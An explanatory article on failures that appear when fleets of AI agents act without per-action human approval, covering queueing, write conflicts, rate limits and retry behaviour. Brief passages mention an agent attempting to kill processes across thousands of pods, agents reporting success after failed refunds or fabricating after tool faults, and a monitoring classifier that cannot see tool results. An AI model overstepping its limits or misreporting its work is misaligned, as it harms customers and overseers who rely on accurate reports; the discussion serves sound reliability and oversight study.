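# Failures that appear only when AI agents act at machine speed

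## How does human approval set the pace of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, for example by editing files, querying databases, sending messages or moving money. Organisations often begin by having a person approve each action. After seeing few mistakes, they drop the approvals, start more copies of the agent and let them run overnight. Some failures appear only then. A payment service rejects further requests, a customer gets the same refund twice, one agent overwrites another's update, or a slow database slows everything that depends on it. This can happen even if the agent is as good at its job as before, because decisions that were reasonable one at a time now arrive faster than the systems around it can handle.

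### Terms and a running example

Definitions of an agent differ, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, draws on several without choosing between them. The Index uses "autonomy" only for automation with no human in the loop, so the word doesn't imply that a machine has a will of its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling an outside service. This definition is simple enough to use for counting. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and tool calls that change something rather than only read information are writes.

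A retailer might use agents to handle customer complaints. An agent reads a complaint, looks up the customer's record (a read), then corrects the record and sends a refund through a payment provider (both writes). An approval gate is a step where a person must accept a proposed action before the software carries it out. Here, an employee sees "refund $40 to this customer" and accepts or rejects it. An agent's supervised pace is the rate at which it acts when every action must pass an approval gate. Machine speed is the rate a fleet of agents reaches without gates by running copies in parallel, operating continuously and taking short steps.

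An agent's pace includes both its throughput, the number of actions it completes per unit of time, and its concurrency, the number of actions it has in progress at once.

The retailer's agents all use the same customer database and the same payment provider. Both are shared systems, a term that covers anything several agents or people depend on, including a quota or a team of employees. Sharing creates coupling, which means that one agent's actions can change the results of another's, or that a problem in one system can spread to another. If two agents work on two complaints from the same customer and one of them changes the customer's balance, the other may calculate its refund from the old balance.

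### What a gate does to pace

An approval gate does four separate things to pace, and removing it undoes all of them at once.

The simplest way human approval sets an agent's pace is by capping how often it can act. If an approver needs 20 seconds to read a proposed write and decide, they can make at most 180 decisions an hour, however many agents are waiting. If an agent needs 30 seconds to prepare each write, a single agent completes one every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour, and the approver is idle for more than half the time. Three agents are enough to keep the approver fully busy. With 200 agents, the total is still 180 an hour, and each agent gets a turn about once every 67 minutes.

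A single approver also makes the writes happen one at a time. If a refund takes two seconds to go through, it finishes long before the approver accepts the next one, so no two refunds are ever in progress together. This leaves untested whether the payment provider and the database can handle overlapping writes from different agents.

Human approval also limits an agent to the hours when someone is there to give it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission by default before every file write and every operating system command. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user therefore could not start a large task and walk away. An unattended agent could run for all 168 hours of the week. A forty-hour work week is less than a quarter of that, and Anthropic's report on who uses Claude Code and how well puts average use at 20 hours a week. When agents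 don't run on nights and weekends, queues in shared systems drain, daily quotas reset, and employees have time to correct bad records before more arrive.

Finally, a person who looks at every action may notice something they weren't asked to look for, such as the same customer requesting a refund twice in five minutes, or a confirmation taking ten seconds instead of the usual two. A rule that only checks whether a refund is within policy would treat the second refund the same as the first. There is rough evidence that people do react to such signs. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 occasions on which users interrupted Claude Code, 17% were in a category for an agent that was "slow, hanging, or excessive", second only to users supplying missing context or corrections. However, that category combines sluggish agents with overactive ones, and the users were watching a session in general,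 not necessarily answering an approval prompt.

### Machine speed comes from copies and hours

A language-model agent is slow compared with ordinary software. The model has to generate text before each tool call, which commonly takes seconds, whereas a conventional script can update a database record in milliseconds. At ten milliseconds each, a script would make 24,000 updates in four minutes. An agent that needs 30 seconds for each update would take more than eight days of continuous running to do the same work.

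So removing human approval from one agent changes little. The retailer's agent would go from 72 writes an hour to 120, still below the 180 that one approver could handle. The large increase comes from running many copies of the agent. Two hundred agents, each writing once every 30 seconds, make 24,000 writes an hour, about 133 times the approver's limit.

Concurrency rises by the same factor, because the average number of actions in progress equals throughput multiplied by the time each action takes. If each refund takes two seconds, 180 an hour means an average of 0.1 in progress, so the payment provider is idle 90% of the time. At 24,000 an hour, the average is about 13. The gap is even wider over a full week, because an approver who works forty hours approves 7,200 writes, while a fleet that never stops makes about four million, or 560 times as many. These numbers are illustrative, and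 decision times and step times vary by deployment.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on one AI safety research problem and posted their findings to a common forum. Together they accumulated 800 hours. If they shared the time equally, each worked about 89 hours, which would take a person more than two working weeks but an agent running nonstop less than four days.

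Some fleets are far larger than the retailer's. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of Claude for research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform; Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000. The company monitored more than a billion agent decisions that month. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1.3 million an hour, or one decision per agent every 80 seconds. The volume is high because there are so many agents, even though each takes longer per step than the 30 seconds assumed for the retailer.

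If a person had spent 20 seconds on each of those decisions, Anthropic would have needed about 7,500 approvers on duty at all hours. It used an automated monitor instead. Mint reports that the monitor checked every action before execution, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviewed activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. These are Anthropic's own figures about itself. Many of the decisions were probably reads, or edits to an agent's own working copy, rather than writes to a shared system, so they put no other agent's work at risk.

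### How people approve in practice

The 20 seconds in the example is for an approver who reads the request. The available data suggest that many approvers do not, at least among programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and described a fatigue in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But when Claude Code presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, so the same people do push back when a request seems worth reading.

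Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approver who answers a prompt every 20 seconds reaches the fiftieth in under 17 minutes.

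This result deserves some caution because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published it in support of replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The experiment also tested for danger, not for repetition or slowness. Repetition and slowness may be harder to spot, since a duplicate refund looks exactly like a legitimate one.

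An approver who accepts every action without reading it still limits an agent's pace, because the agent must wait for each approval in turn and gets none outside working hours. But the approver won't notice if an action is wrong. A supervised trial can therefore avoid failures caused by a high volume of actions because approval is slow, and a team that credits its careful reviewers for the clean record may be mistaken.

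### Are supervised agents already fast?

Many users of programming agents no longer approve each action, so for these agents a comparison that starts from 180 approvals an hour is largely out of date. In Anthropic's study, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts bypassed, and almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. In that mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions in place of the human approver.

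Human involvement looks more common across the wider range of agents that Anthropic's customers build, where the study found some sign of a person in the loop for 73% of tool calls. That figure is an upper bound, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. A person in the loop also may not be approving each step. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, and one explanation Anthropic offers is that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Nearly half of these tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test a result before they release it, so we can only guess how the staff of a refund desk would behave.

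How the objection affects the gap depends on which shortcut people take. The table compares several shortcuts at the retailer with the ungated fleet's 24,000 writes an hour. The rows with an approver assume there are enough agents to keep that person busy.

| Arrangement | Writes per hour | The fleet makes |
|---|---|---|
| One approver reads every write, 20 seconds each | 180 | 133 times as many |
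| One person watches five agents that need no approval | 600 | 40 times as many |
| One approver accepts batches of ten, 30 seconds a batch | 1,200 | 20 times as many |
| One approver clicks without reading, 2 seconds each | 1,800 | 13 times as many |

These shortcuts shrink the gap by as much as a factor of ten, but it remains large because they mostly reduce decision time. They don't add 200 copies or keep agents working overnight. Over a forty-hour week, the person with five agents oversees 24,000 writes, as many as the fleet makes in an hour. Batching also makes a trial more useful, because ten writes accepted together may go out together and expose the shared systems to some overlap.

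Usage data are consistent with approval slowing each agent only modestly. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so in an ordinary session the agent soon returns to its user whether or not each action needed approval. Only one stretch in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more finished code changes for review than those who did not. That is about the gain one would expect if approval had been a modest delay, though adopters may differ from other users in ways that explain part of the difference, and finished changes are not the same as actions.

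An agent can work outside working hours once nobody needs to be present to approve its actions. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, where a classifier checks their actions instead of a person, and reviews their work in the morning. An automatic check removes the limits that human approval places on how fast an agent acts, in what sequence and at what hours, but it only partly replaces a person's chance of noticing a problem. It can stop a bulk action that arrives as one command. Inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent's attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. But in the design that Anthropic first described, the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and not the results that the tools returned. It therefore could not have seen that a database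 had begun to answer slowly, or that a different agent had sent the same customer a refund a minute earlier.

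## Why do failures that depend on volume stay hidden at supervised pace?

Agents can work for weeks in a supervised trial without trouble, then fail within hours of working without approval. Often the agents themselves haven't changed. How much a trial can reveal depends on how the number of failures grows with the number of actions.

### Three kinds of growth

Some failures grow in proportion to volume. If an agent misreads one complaint in 1,000 and refunds the wrong amount, ten times as many refunds will include about ten times as many wrong ones. The error rate stays the same, so a supervised trial of a few thousand refunds gives a reasonable estimate of it.

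Other failures grow faster than volume because they need two actions to coincide. One agent's write spoils another's only if both concern the same record at about the same time. If agents take ten times as many actions in the same period, each action has ten times as many others to collide with, so collisions rise about a hundredfold. A supervised trial may turn up a few, but they will make up a much smaller share of actions than they do at machine speed.

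Other failures start only above a threshold. If a payment provider accepts 10,000 requests a day and refuses the rest, a trial that sends 1,440 requests per eight-hour day will get no refusals, even if it runs for a year.

The table applies this to the retailer at 180 writes an hour with one approver and 24,000 an hour with no approval gate. The conflict figures come from a formula derived below.

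| Failure | One approver, 180 writes an hour | Fleet, 24,000 writes an hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount, once in 1,000 writes | One in 5.6 hours | 24 an hour | 133 times |
| Two agents' writes conflict | One in 18.5 hours | 960 an hour | About 17,800 times |
| Refusals under a quota of 10,000 a day | None | Every request after the first 25 minutes | From none |

A proportional failure can also push something else past a threshold, such as the number of errors staff can correct. If an employee needs ten minutes to correct a wrong refund, one person can easily keep up with the trial's mistakes. The fleet's 24 wrong refunds an hour would occupy four people without a break. With only three, the backlog would grow by six every hour.

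### Why a shared system seems fast until it is nearly full

The earlier count of refunds in progress used Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof, using a supermarket as the example. The total time all customers spend in the store in a day, divided by the length of the day, is the average number of people in the store. The same total divided by the number of customers is the average length of a visit. Since the arrival rate is the number of customers divided by the length of the day, multiplying it by the average visit gives the average number in the store. The law holds whether customers come steadily or all at once, and in whatever order the cashiers serve them.

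Little's law relates three measurements, but predicting how long requests will take at a higher rate requires a model of the queue. The simplest model has a single server that handles one request at a time and can finish μ (mu) requests per unit of time. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is then W = 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the arrival rate. In *Queuing models*, a lecture at MIT, Wu (2026) derives this formula for requests that arrive at random, processing times that vary randomly around an average, and a queue in a steady state, which is possible only if λ is below μ.

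Suppose the retailer's agents read and correct customer records through an internal service that can finish 10 requests a second.

| Requests a second | Requests an hour | Capacity in use | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 180 | 0.5% | 0.1 seconds | 0.005 |
| 6.7 | 24,000 | 67% | 0.3 seconds | 2 |
| 9 | 32,400 | 90% | 1 second | 9 |
| 9.9 | 35,640 | 99% | 10 seconds | 99 |

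At supervised pace, a request takes about half a millisecond longer than it would on an idle service, which nobody would notice. At the fleet's 24,000 requests an hour, the average response time is still 0.3 seconds. If the company then adds 35% more traffic, the average rises to one second, and a further 10% raises it to ten seconds. Response time depends on spare capacity, which the last increase cuts from 1 request a second to 0.1. At 10 requests a second or more, the queue has no steady state and grows for as long as the traffic continues.

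The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every request takes exactly a tenth of a second to process, another formula in Wu's lecture gives 0.55 seconds at 9 requests a second and about 5 seconds at 9.9. These times are roughly half as long as the earlier ones, but they rise nearly as steeply.

Real services also have limited room for waiting requests and refuse the rest. If this one can hold ten requests, including the one in progress, Wu's formula for a limited queue implies that at 24,000 requests an hour it refuses about 0.6% of them, or 140 an hour, and at 32,400 it refuses about 5%. At 180 an hour, the chance that a request is refused is about one in 100 billion trillion. The risk rises smoothly with volume, but no trial at supervised pace could distinguish it from a risk that is zero below some threshold.

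### Conflicts grow with the square of the pace

For a conflict to happen, one agent must read a record, a second agent must change it, and the first must then write based on what it read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) formally defines a conflict as this sequence and adds the condition that the second agent's value differs from the one the first agent read. The time between the first agent's read and its write is the conflict window, w.

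Suppose the agents together make λ writes an hour and spread them evenly over K records. During one agent's window, the others make about λw writes. Each of those has a one in K chance of landing on the record that the agent has read, so the chance that the agent's own write conflicts is about λw/K. Multiplying by the number of writes an hour gives the conflict rate:

λ × λw/K = λ²w/K

The pace enters twice, because a higher λ means more writes that can suffer a conflict and more writes that can cause one.

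With 10,000 records and a 60-second window (two of the agent's 30-second steps), three other writes fall inside each window at 180 writes an hour. Each write then has a three in 10,000 chance of a conflict, so the retailer can expect one conflict every 18.5 hours. At 24,000 writes an hour, 400 other writes fall inside each window. The chance of a conflict rises to 4% per write, so the retailer can expect 960 conflicts an hour.

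The long window between reading and writing is specific to agents. A conventional script that reads a record and writes it back within ten milliseconds could also make 24,000 writes an hour, but its expected rate would be about one conflict every six hours. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on multi-agent systems, that other agents can change the shared data several times while one agent is still working out what to do.

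The formula assumes that writes come at random times and that no safeguard, such as a record lock or a rule assigning each customer to one agent, prevents agents from editing the same record at once. It also treats all the other writes in the window as coming from other agents. This makes little difference for a fleet of 200, but in a trial with three agents, a third of those writes are the agent's own, and the true rate is closer to one conflict in 28 hours. A trial with one agent could reveal only conflicts with employees or other software that edit the same records.

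Writes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across records. If 100 of the 10,000 records receive half of all the writes, the supervised conflict rate rises about 25-fold, to one conflict every 44 minutes. At machine speed, each of those busy records receives 120 writes an hour, or two in every window, so an agent working on one will usually find that another agent has changed it. About 10,600 of the fleet's 24,000 writes an hour would then conflict. The simple formula gives a higher number because it counts a write twice if two others interfere with it. Busy records make conflicts easier to discover in a trial, provided the trial includes them. A team that tests its agents on a few quiet accounts will see fewer conflicts than even the formula predicts.

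The squared growth in conflicts also depends on K staying the same. If the retailer's writes increased 133-fold because it had 133 times as many customers, the chance of a conflict would stay at three in 10,000 per write, and the fleet would cause about seven conflicts an hour. When a company removes approval to get through the same customers' work faster, K stays the same, so the chance of a conflict per write rises.

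### Waiting for approval makes each write riskier

Approval lowers λ, but it also lengthens w. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund while its limit is £100, then waits for a person to approve it. During the wait, the limit may fall to £50, or another worker may issue the refund. Neither could have happened unnoticed if the agent had acted immediately on what it read.

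If the window between reading and writing grows from one minute to ten, the supervised conflict rate rises tenfold, to about one every two hours. The fleet, with its one-minute window, still causes about 1,800 times as many conflicts. By Little's law, 180 writes an hour with a ten-minute window mean that 30 proposals are open at any moment. This case therefore assumes many more agents than the three that keep an approver busy.

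The supervised trial and the fleet differ less in conflicts per write than in total conflicts. With a ten-minute window, each supervised write has a 0.3% chance of a conflict, compared with 4% for each of the fleet's writes. If 200 agents share one approver and each waits about 67 minutes for its turn, the chance rises to 2%, and the trial produces three to four conflicts an hour. Beyond a window of about two and a quarter hours, a supervised write is more likely to conflict than one of the fleet's. A long approval queue can therefore expose conflicts, and a team that sees them might blame the queue and expect them to stop once it is removed. Removing the queue might lower the rate per write, but the total would still rise because there would be so many more writes.

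Many of these conflicts do no harm. If the customer's name changes while the £80 refund waits, or the limit falls only to £90, the refund is still justified. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a change to something the agent has read from a change that removes the reason for its action. The formula counts every change to something the agent has read, so it overstates the damage by an amount that nobody seems to have measured. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, 40% of the changes left the agent's action justified, but they chose that proportion themselves.

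### An older warning from databases

In *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution*, Gray, Helland and colleagues (1996) described a similar problem in databases that keep a full copy of the data on each of several computers, called nodes, and let users update any copy. They calculated that ten times as many nodes, with the traffic they bring, would cause a thousand times as many deadlocks or reconciliations. In a deadlock, transactions wait for one another and none can finish. A reconciliation repairs conflicting updates, as when a couple with $1,000 in a joint account each write a check for the full amount.

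The thousandfold increase assumes that every update must reach all the copies before it is complete. Ten times as many nodes start ten times as many transactions a second. Each transaction takes ten times as long because it has ten times as many copies to change, so a hundred times as many are in progress at once. In the model, this makes each transaction a hundred times as likely to deadlock, and because ten times as many start each second, total deadlocks rise a thousandfold. Deadlocks grow even faster with transaction size, rising with the fifth power of the number of updates in each transaction. Gray and colleagues called the result a "scaleup pitfall", in which a prototype with two connected nodes works well in a demonstration but the same design fails at full size.

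The retailer has one copy of its customer database, so its conflicts grow with the square of the pace, not the cube. But one of the 1996 equations, for portable computers that work offline all day and exchange updates at night, is λ²w/K in different letters. In that case, λ is the number of updates from all the computers per unit of time, w is the time they spend offline, and K is the number of items in the database. An agent that reads a record and reasons about it for a minute is like a computer that goes offline for a minute.

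These results come from a simple model that assumes all items are equally busy and ignores message delays, which Gray and colleagues expected to make matters worse. But they also found that if the database grows along with the number of nodes, ten times as many nodes bring only ten times as many deadlocks. *Don't be lazy, be consistent*, a later paper on a replicated database called Postgres-R, accepted the diagnosis but attributed the growth to methods that coordinate every operation separately. How steeply deadlocks increase therefore depends partly on the system's design, which is another reason not to estimate the increase from a small trial.

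### Supervised agents slow down when the system does

The waiting times in the table above assume an open workload, in which requests keep arriving at the same rate however slow the service becomes. In a closed workload, a fixed number of users each wait for a response before sending another request. In *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse* (2023), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, ranks this distinction among the most important concepts in computer systems performance.

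Requiring approval before each write makes an agent's workload closed, meaning the agent has at most one write outstanding at a time. Three supervised agents can therefore never put more than three writes in the queue. The workload also slows when the records service does, even if nobody notices the problem. Suppose the approver watches each write finish before turning to the next. If the service slows from a tenth of a second to ten seconds per write, the approver's rate falls from 179 approvals an hour to 120.

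If each new complaint starts an agent automatically, a slow database doesn't reduce the number of new requests, because customers keep complaining at the same rate. If 11 requests a second arrive at a service that can finish 10, then after an hour 3,600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits six minutes.

Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006) compared open and closed workloads that kept the server busy for the same fraction of the time. They sent a web server one day of requests from the 1998 football World Cup site, ran the database of a model online bookstore, and simulated an auction site. At high load, response times were orders of magnitude longer with the open workload. A supervised trial can therefore mislead even if it somehow keeps the shared systems as busy as the fleet later will. Their paper, *Open Versus Closed*, warns of the same error in capacity planning, where a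 forecast from a closed model underestimates the delays that an open workload will cause.

A workload can stay closed after approval is removed. If the retailer runs 200 agents and each waits for a response before sending its next request, the queue can't exceed 200 requests. If each request takes a tenth of a second to process, the last in line waits about 20 seconds. Schroeder and colleagues found that a closed workload behaves more like an open one as the number of users grows, but only slowly. When some requests took far longer to process than others, response times were still much shorter with 1,000 users than under the open workload.

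Many fleets probably fall in between, because new tasks arrive whether or not earlier ones have finished, but each agent works through its own task one request at a time. The 2006 paper calls this a partly open system. Its rule of thumb is that such a system behaves like an open one with about five requests or fewer per visit, and like a closed one with ten or more. The retailer's agents make two or three requests per complaint, so a fleet that starts an agent for every complaint would count as open. An agent that makes hundreds of calls in one programming task would be closer to a closed workload. The rule comes from websites, and the cutoff moved between 5 and 20 requests depending on how much processing times varied, so it is only a rough guide for agents.

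### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the retailer's supervised trial ends without a failure. Surgeons face the same situation when an operation has not yet led to a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that, after n cases without the event, they use 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability, as long as n is above 30. This rule works because, if the event has probability p in each case, the chance of n cases in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

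A forty-hour week of supervised work yields 7,200 writes. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 2,400. At 24,000 writes an hour, that rate would mean ten failures an hour. A week without failures at supervised pace doesn't rule this out, even for failures that grow only in proportion to volume.

For failures that grow faster than the number of actions, the bound is wrong at the higher pace. The rule assumes that every action has the same independent chance of failure, but a write's chance of conflict depends on how many other writes are going on. At 180 writes an hour, the retailer should expect about two conflicts in forty hours, but about one such week in nine would have none. After a week without conflicts, the team would conclude with 95% confidence that at most one write in 2,400 conflicts. That is correct for the trial, where the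 true rate is about one in 3,300, but the fleet's true rate is one in 25, nearly a hundred times the supposed maximum.

More supervised weeks lower the bound for supervised pace but leave the rate at machine speed as uncertain as before. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical critique of such bounds, warns that an upper limit chosen for caution may backfire when people reuse it in later predictions or decisions, and it recommends using all the available information. In the retailer's case, that includes the facts that conflicts occur only when two writes meet and that the provider has a quota.

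### Which near misses are visible in advance?

Some systems show signs of strain before they fail. A careful team would notice these signs, and the supervised trial alone may be enough to forecast the failure.

Utilisation, the fraction of time that a service is busy, is the most useful sign because it grows in proportion to traffic. If the records service is busy 0.5% of the time at 180 requests an hour, it will be busy about 67% of the time at 24,000 and will reach its limit at 36,000. Engineers can calculate this before they remove any approvals, when response time would be almost no help. The forecast requires access to the service's own measurements, which a customer of an outside provider may not have, and it assumes that the agents' requests will need as much processing time as they did in the trial.

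Refused requests can also give warning, because a service with a short queue starts to turn away a small share of its traffic well before it reaches full capacity. The team has to count refusals directly, because if the agents' software resends refused requests without reporting them, a report on completed refunds will show nothing unusual.

A team can count version conflicts if its system gives each record a version number and checks that number before accepting a write. Each rejected write is a near miss the team can record. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists several widely used forms of this check, including ones in HTTP, the web's basic protocol; Kubernetes, which manages computing clusters; and DynamoDB, a database service. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for programming agents that rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent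 read it, then returns the current state so the agent can try again. In a test of *S-Bus* (2026), another system for coordinating agents, version checks caught all 45 conflicts the experimenters had set up.

Even a few version conflicts are informative if the team knows how their number grows with pace. If a forty-hour trial produces two, scaling by the square of the pace gives an estimate of about 110 to 3,200 an hour for the fleet. The range is wide because it is based on only two events, but even the lower end is high enough to justify acting. Without version checks, however, a later write replaces the earlier one without raising an error, so the team counts zero conflicts at any pace.

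Some thresholds give no such warning. Under a daily quota of 10,000 requests, the 10,000th succeeds as quickly as the first, and the next one fails. A team can watch for this if the provider publishes the quota or reports how much of it is left. But a payment provider might also suspend accounts that issue refunds unusually fast, and keep the exact limit secret so that fraudsters can't stay just below it. The team then can't measure how close it is to the limit. Increasing the pace gradually would reveal the limit only once the account had crossed it, and the account may stay suspended after the refunds slow down. Similarly, in a metastable failure, an overloaded system stays overloaded even after the extra traffic has gone.

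## What happens when agents exceed the limits of the systems and people they depend on?

A fleet of agents can run into several limits besides a daily quota. In each case, the service refuses a request because the customer has already sent too many, even though the service may be working properly and the request may be valid.

### How a service decides to refuse

Many services enforce a rate limit with a token bucket. The service gives each customer a bucket, which is a counter that holds up to a fixed number of tokens. Each request uses one token, and the service adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. The service refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

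Suppose the retailer's payment provider limits refunds with a bucket that holds 100 tokens and refills at five a second, and each refund uses one token. With one approver, a refund goes out every 20 seconds and its token is replaced within a fifth of a second, so the bucket never drops below 99. The fleet sends 24,000 refunds an hour, or about 6.7 a second, so the bucket loses about 1.7 tokens a second and is empty after a minute. After that, the provider accepts 18,000 refunds an hour and refuses 6,000.

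Bursts can empty the bucket even when the average rate is low. If someone restarts all 200 agents at once and each begins with a request, about half of those requests fail, even if the agents then do nothing for an hour. Someone who approves one action at a time can't cause such a burst.

A concurrency cap limits how many requests a customer may have in progress at once. If each refund takes two seconds, a cap of ten allows five refunds a second, or 18,000 an hour. The same cap allows fewer requests when the service slows down. If each refund takes four seconds, it allows only 9,000 an hour.

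Limits also differ in how long they block a customer. An empty bucket gets a new token within a fifth of a second. But once the fleet uses up its daily quota, which takes 25 minutes, every refund fails until the quota resets, possibly more than 23 hours later.

When requests exceed a rate limit, web services normally refuse them with the HTTP status code 429, which means "Too Many Requests". They may add a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time to try again. Some limits are easier to miss. GitHub's *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) announced caps on the computing resources that a single query to the code-hosting service can use, but GitHub doesn't publish all the details. A query that exceeds the caps may return partial results along with errors. An agent that reads the results and ignores the errors could mistake part of a list for the whole.

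A slow service can also use up a customer's allowance. Since July 2025, GitHub has counted queries that time out toward the customer's hourly limit, according to its *Including timeouts in primary rate limits* (2025). Checking the remaining allowance doesn't use up the main allowance, but a large number of checks in a short time triggers a secondary limit, according to GitHub's *Rate limits for /rate_limit REST API endpoint* (2023). A fleet whose agents all check before every action could therefore trigger that secondary limit.

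### Agents can lock out everyone else on the account

Services usually count requests by account or by credential, the key that software uses to identify itself. Suppose the retailer's refund desk and a nightly program that settles returned orders share the agents' payment account. Twenty-five minutes after the fleet starts, the agents have reached the account's request limit, and an employee with a customer on the phone can't issue a refund. The nightly program fails too, and the people who maintain it may not know that the agents exist.

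Even if the refund desk and the nightly program need 4,000 requests a day on top of the supervised trial's 1,440, the total is little more than half of the 10,000 allowed. If the trial runs on a test account with a separate quota, no amount of trial traffic can reveal the problem.

It isn't always clear which programs share an allowance. GitHub's tool for checking limits used to list uploads of security scan results as a separate category with its own 5,000 requests. GitHub's *Deprecation notice* (2026) explains that the uploads actually drew on the same 5,000 as ordinary requests, and that customers misread how much they had left. GitHub scheduled the misleading entry for removal in May 2026. This allowance renews every hour, so a fleet of agents making 24,000 requests an hour with one credential would use it up in 12.5 minutes. Security scans using that credential would then be unable to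 upload their results for the rest of the hour. This scenario is inferred from how the allowance works and is not a reported incident.

The language model's provider also sets limits, usually on requests per minute and tokens per minute. Tokens here are the small pieces of text that a model processes, not the tokens in the bucket. If preparing a write takes one request of 10,000 tokens, the supervised agents use 30,000 tokens a minute and the fleet uses 4 million. A limit of 2 million tokens a minute would never affect the trial but would delay half of the fleet's work.

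An agent can't reason its way around this refusal because it needs the model to reason, so the software that runs the agents has to handle it. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler that reads the remaining allowance from the provider's responses and pauses agents when little is left. The scheduler also counts requests and tokens per minute itself, since some providers don't report what remains. Even small groups of agents may need such a system. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), a study in which four language models worked together on reasoning problems, used a shared token counter and delayed or split any request that might exceed the quota.

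### What does an agent do after a refusal?

An agent might mark a complaint as refunded in the customer's record before the payment provider refuses the refund. The result then depends on how the agent responds and which limit it has hit.

| Agent's response | Token bucket is empty | Daily quota is used up |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, then tries again | The refund goes out a little late | The refund goes out the next day, if the agent is still running |
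| Tries again at once | It may work, but takes a token from another agent | It fails every time until the quota resets |
| Uses another tool, such as store credit | The customer gets something, perhaps without the usual checks | The whole fleet may move to the other tool |
| Stops | One record is wrong and one customer unpaid | The same happens with every complaint until the reset |
| Reports success | The customer waits for money that isn't coming | Thousands of customers do |

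Immediate retries also add to the load on a struggling service, and if the first attempt succeeded, a retry may pay the customer twice. Stopping would do less harm if the agent sent the refund before updating the record, because there would be nothing to undo if the refund were refused. If one person approved each write and watched it finish, they would probably see the first error before the second complaint came up.

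Researchers study these responses through fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail while an agent is using it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. It judged success by the final state of a simulated database, for example whether a confirmed booking existed in the right passenger's name, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming to have finished.

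One part of the study tested faults separately, with 80 runs for each type and a fault on roughly one in six tool calls. Agents completed 79 of the 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with truncated responses and 75 with rate-limit refusals. Gupta found that agents tended to abandon a task after a refusal when they could have retried. However, the gap between refusals and timeouts is only four runs, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five if the two faults were equally harmful.

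Gupta also compared two agent designs on a mixture of faults. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which also has the agent reflect on what went wrong, recovered from only 35 of 52 and made more additional tool calls per fault (1.8, compared with 1.2). In a fleet, those extra calls would use up more of a shared limit.

These results probably make refusals look easier to handle than they are at machine speed. The test software chose which calls to refuse at random, so an immediate retry had about a five in six chance of success. When a fleet of agents has used up a daily quota, every retry fails until the quota resets. Agents in the test also could not use up each other's allowances. Both models tested are well behind those now in use.

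Newer work suggests that explicit refusals may be among the easier faults to fix. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded the responses that agents got from real tools, then reran the agents with one of 12 kinds of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, agents confidently used incorrect output rather than crashing. Adding a retry rule raised the weakest agent's success with timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, it succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever fix was tried. An agent's software can recognise a 429, like a timeout, and retry after a wait. GitHub's partial results are more like incorrect output, unless the software checks for the accompanying errors.

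A better model may not solve the problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested nine kinds of fault on 30 tasks with a real file system, database and local web server. It concluded that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which studied agents that reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, is subtitled "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

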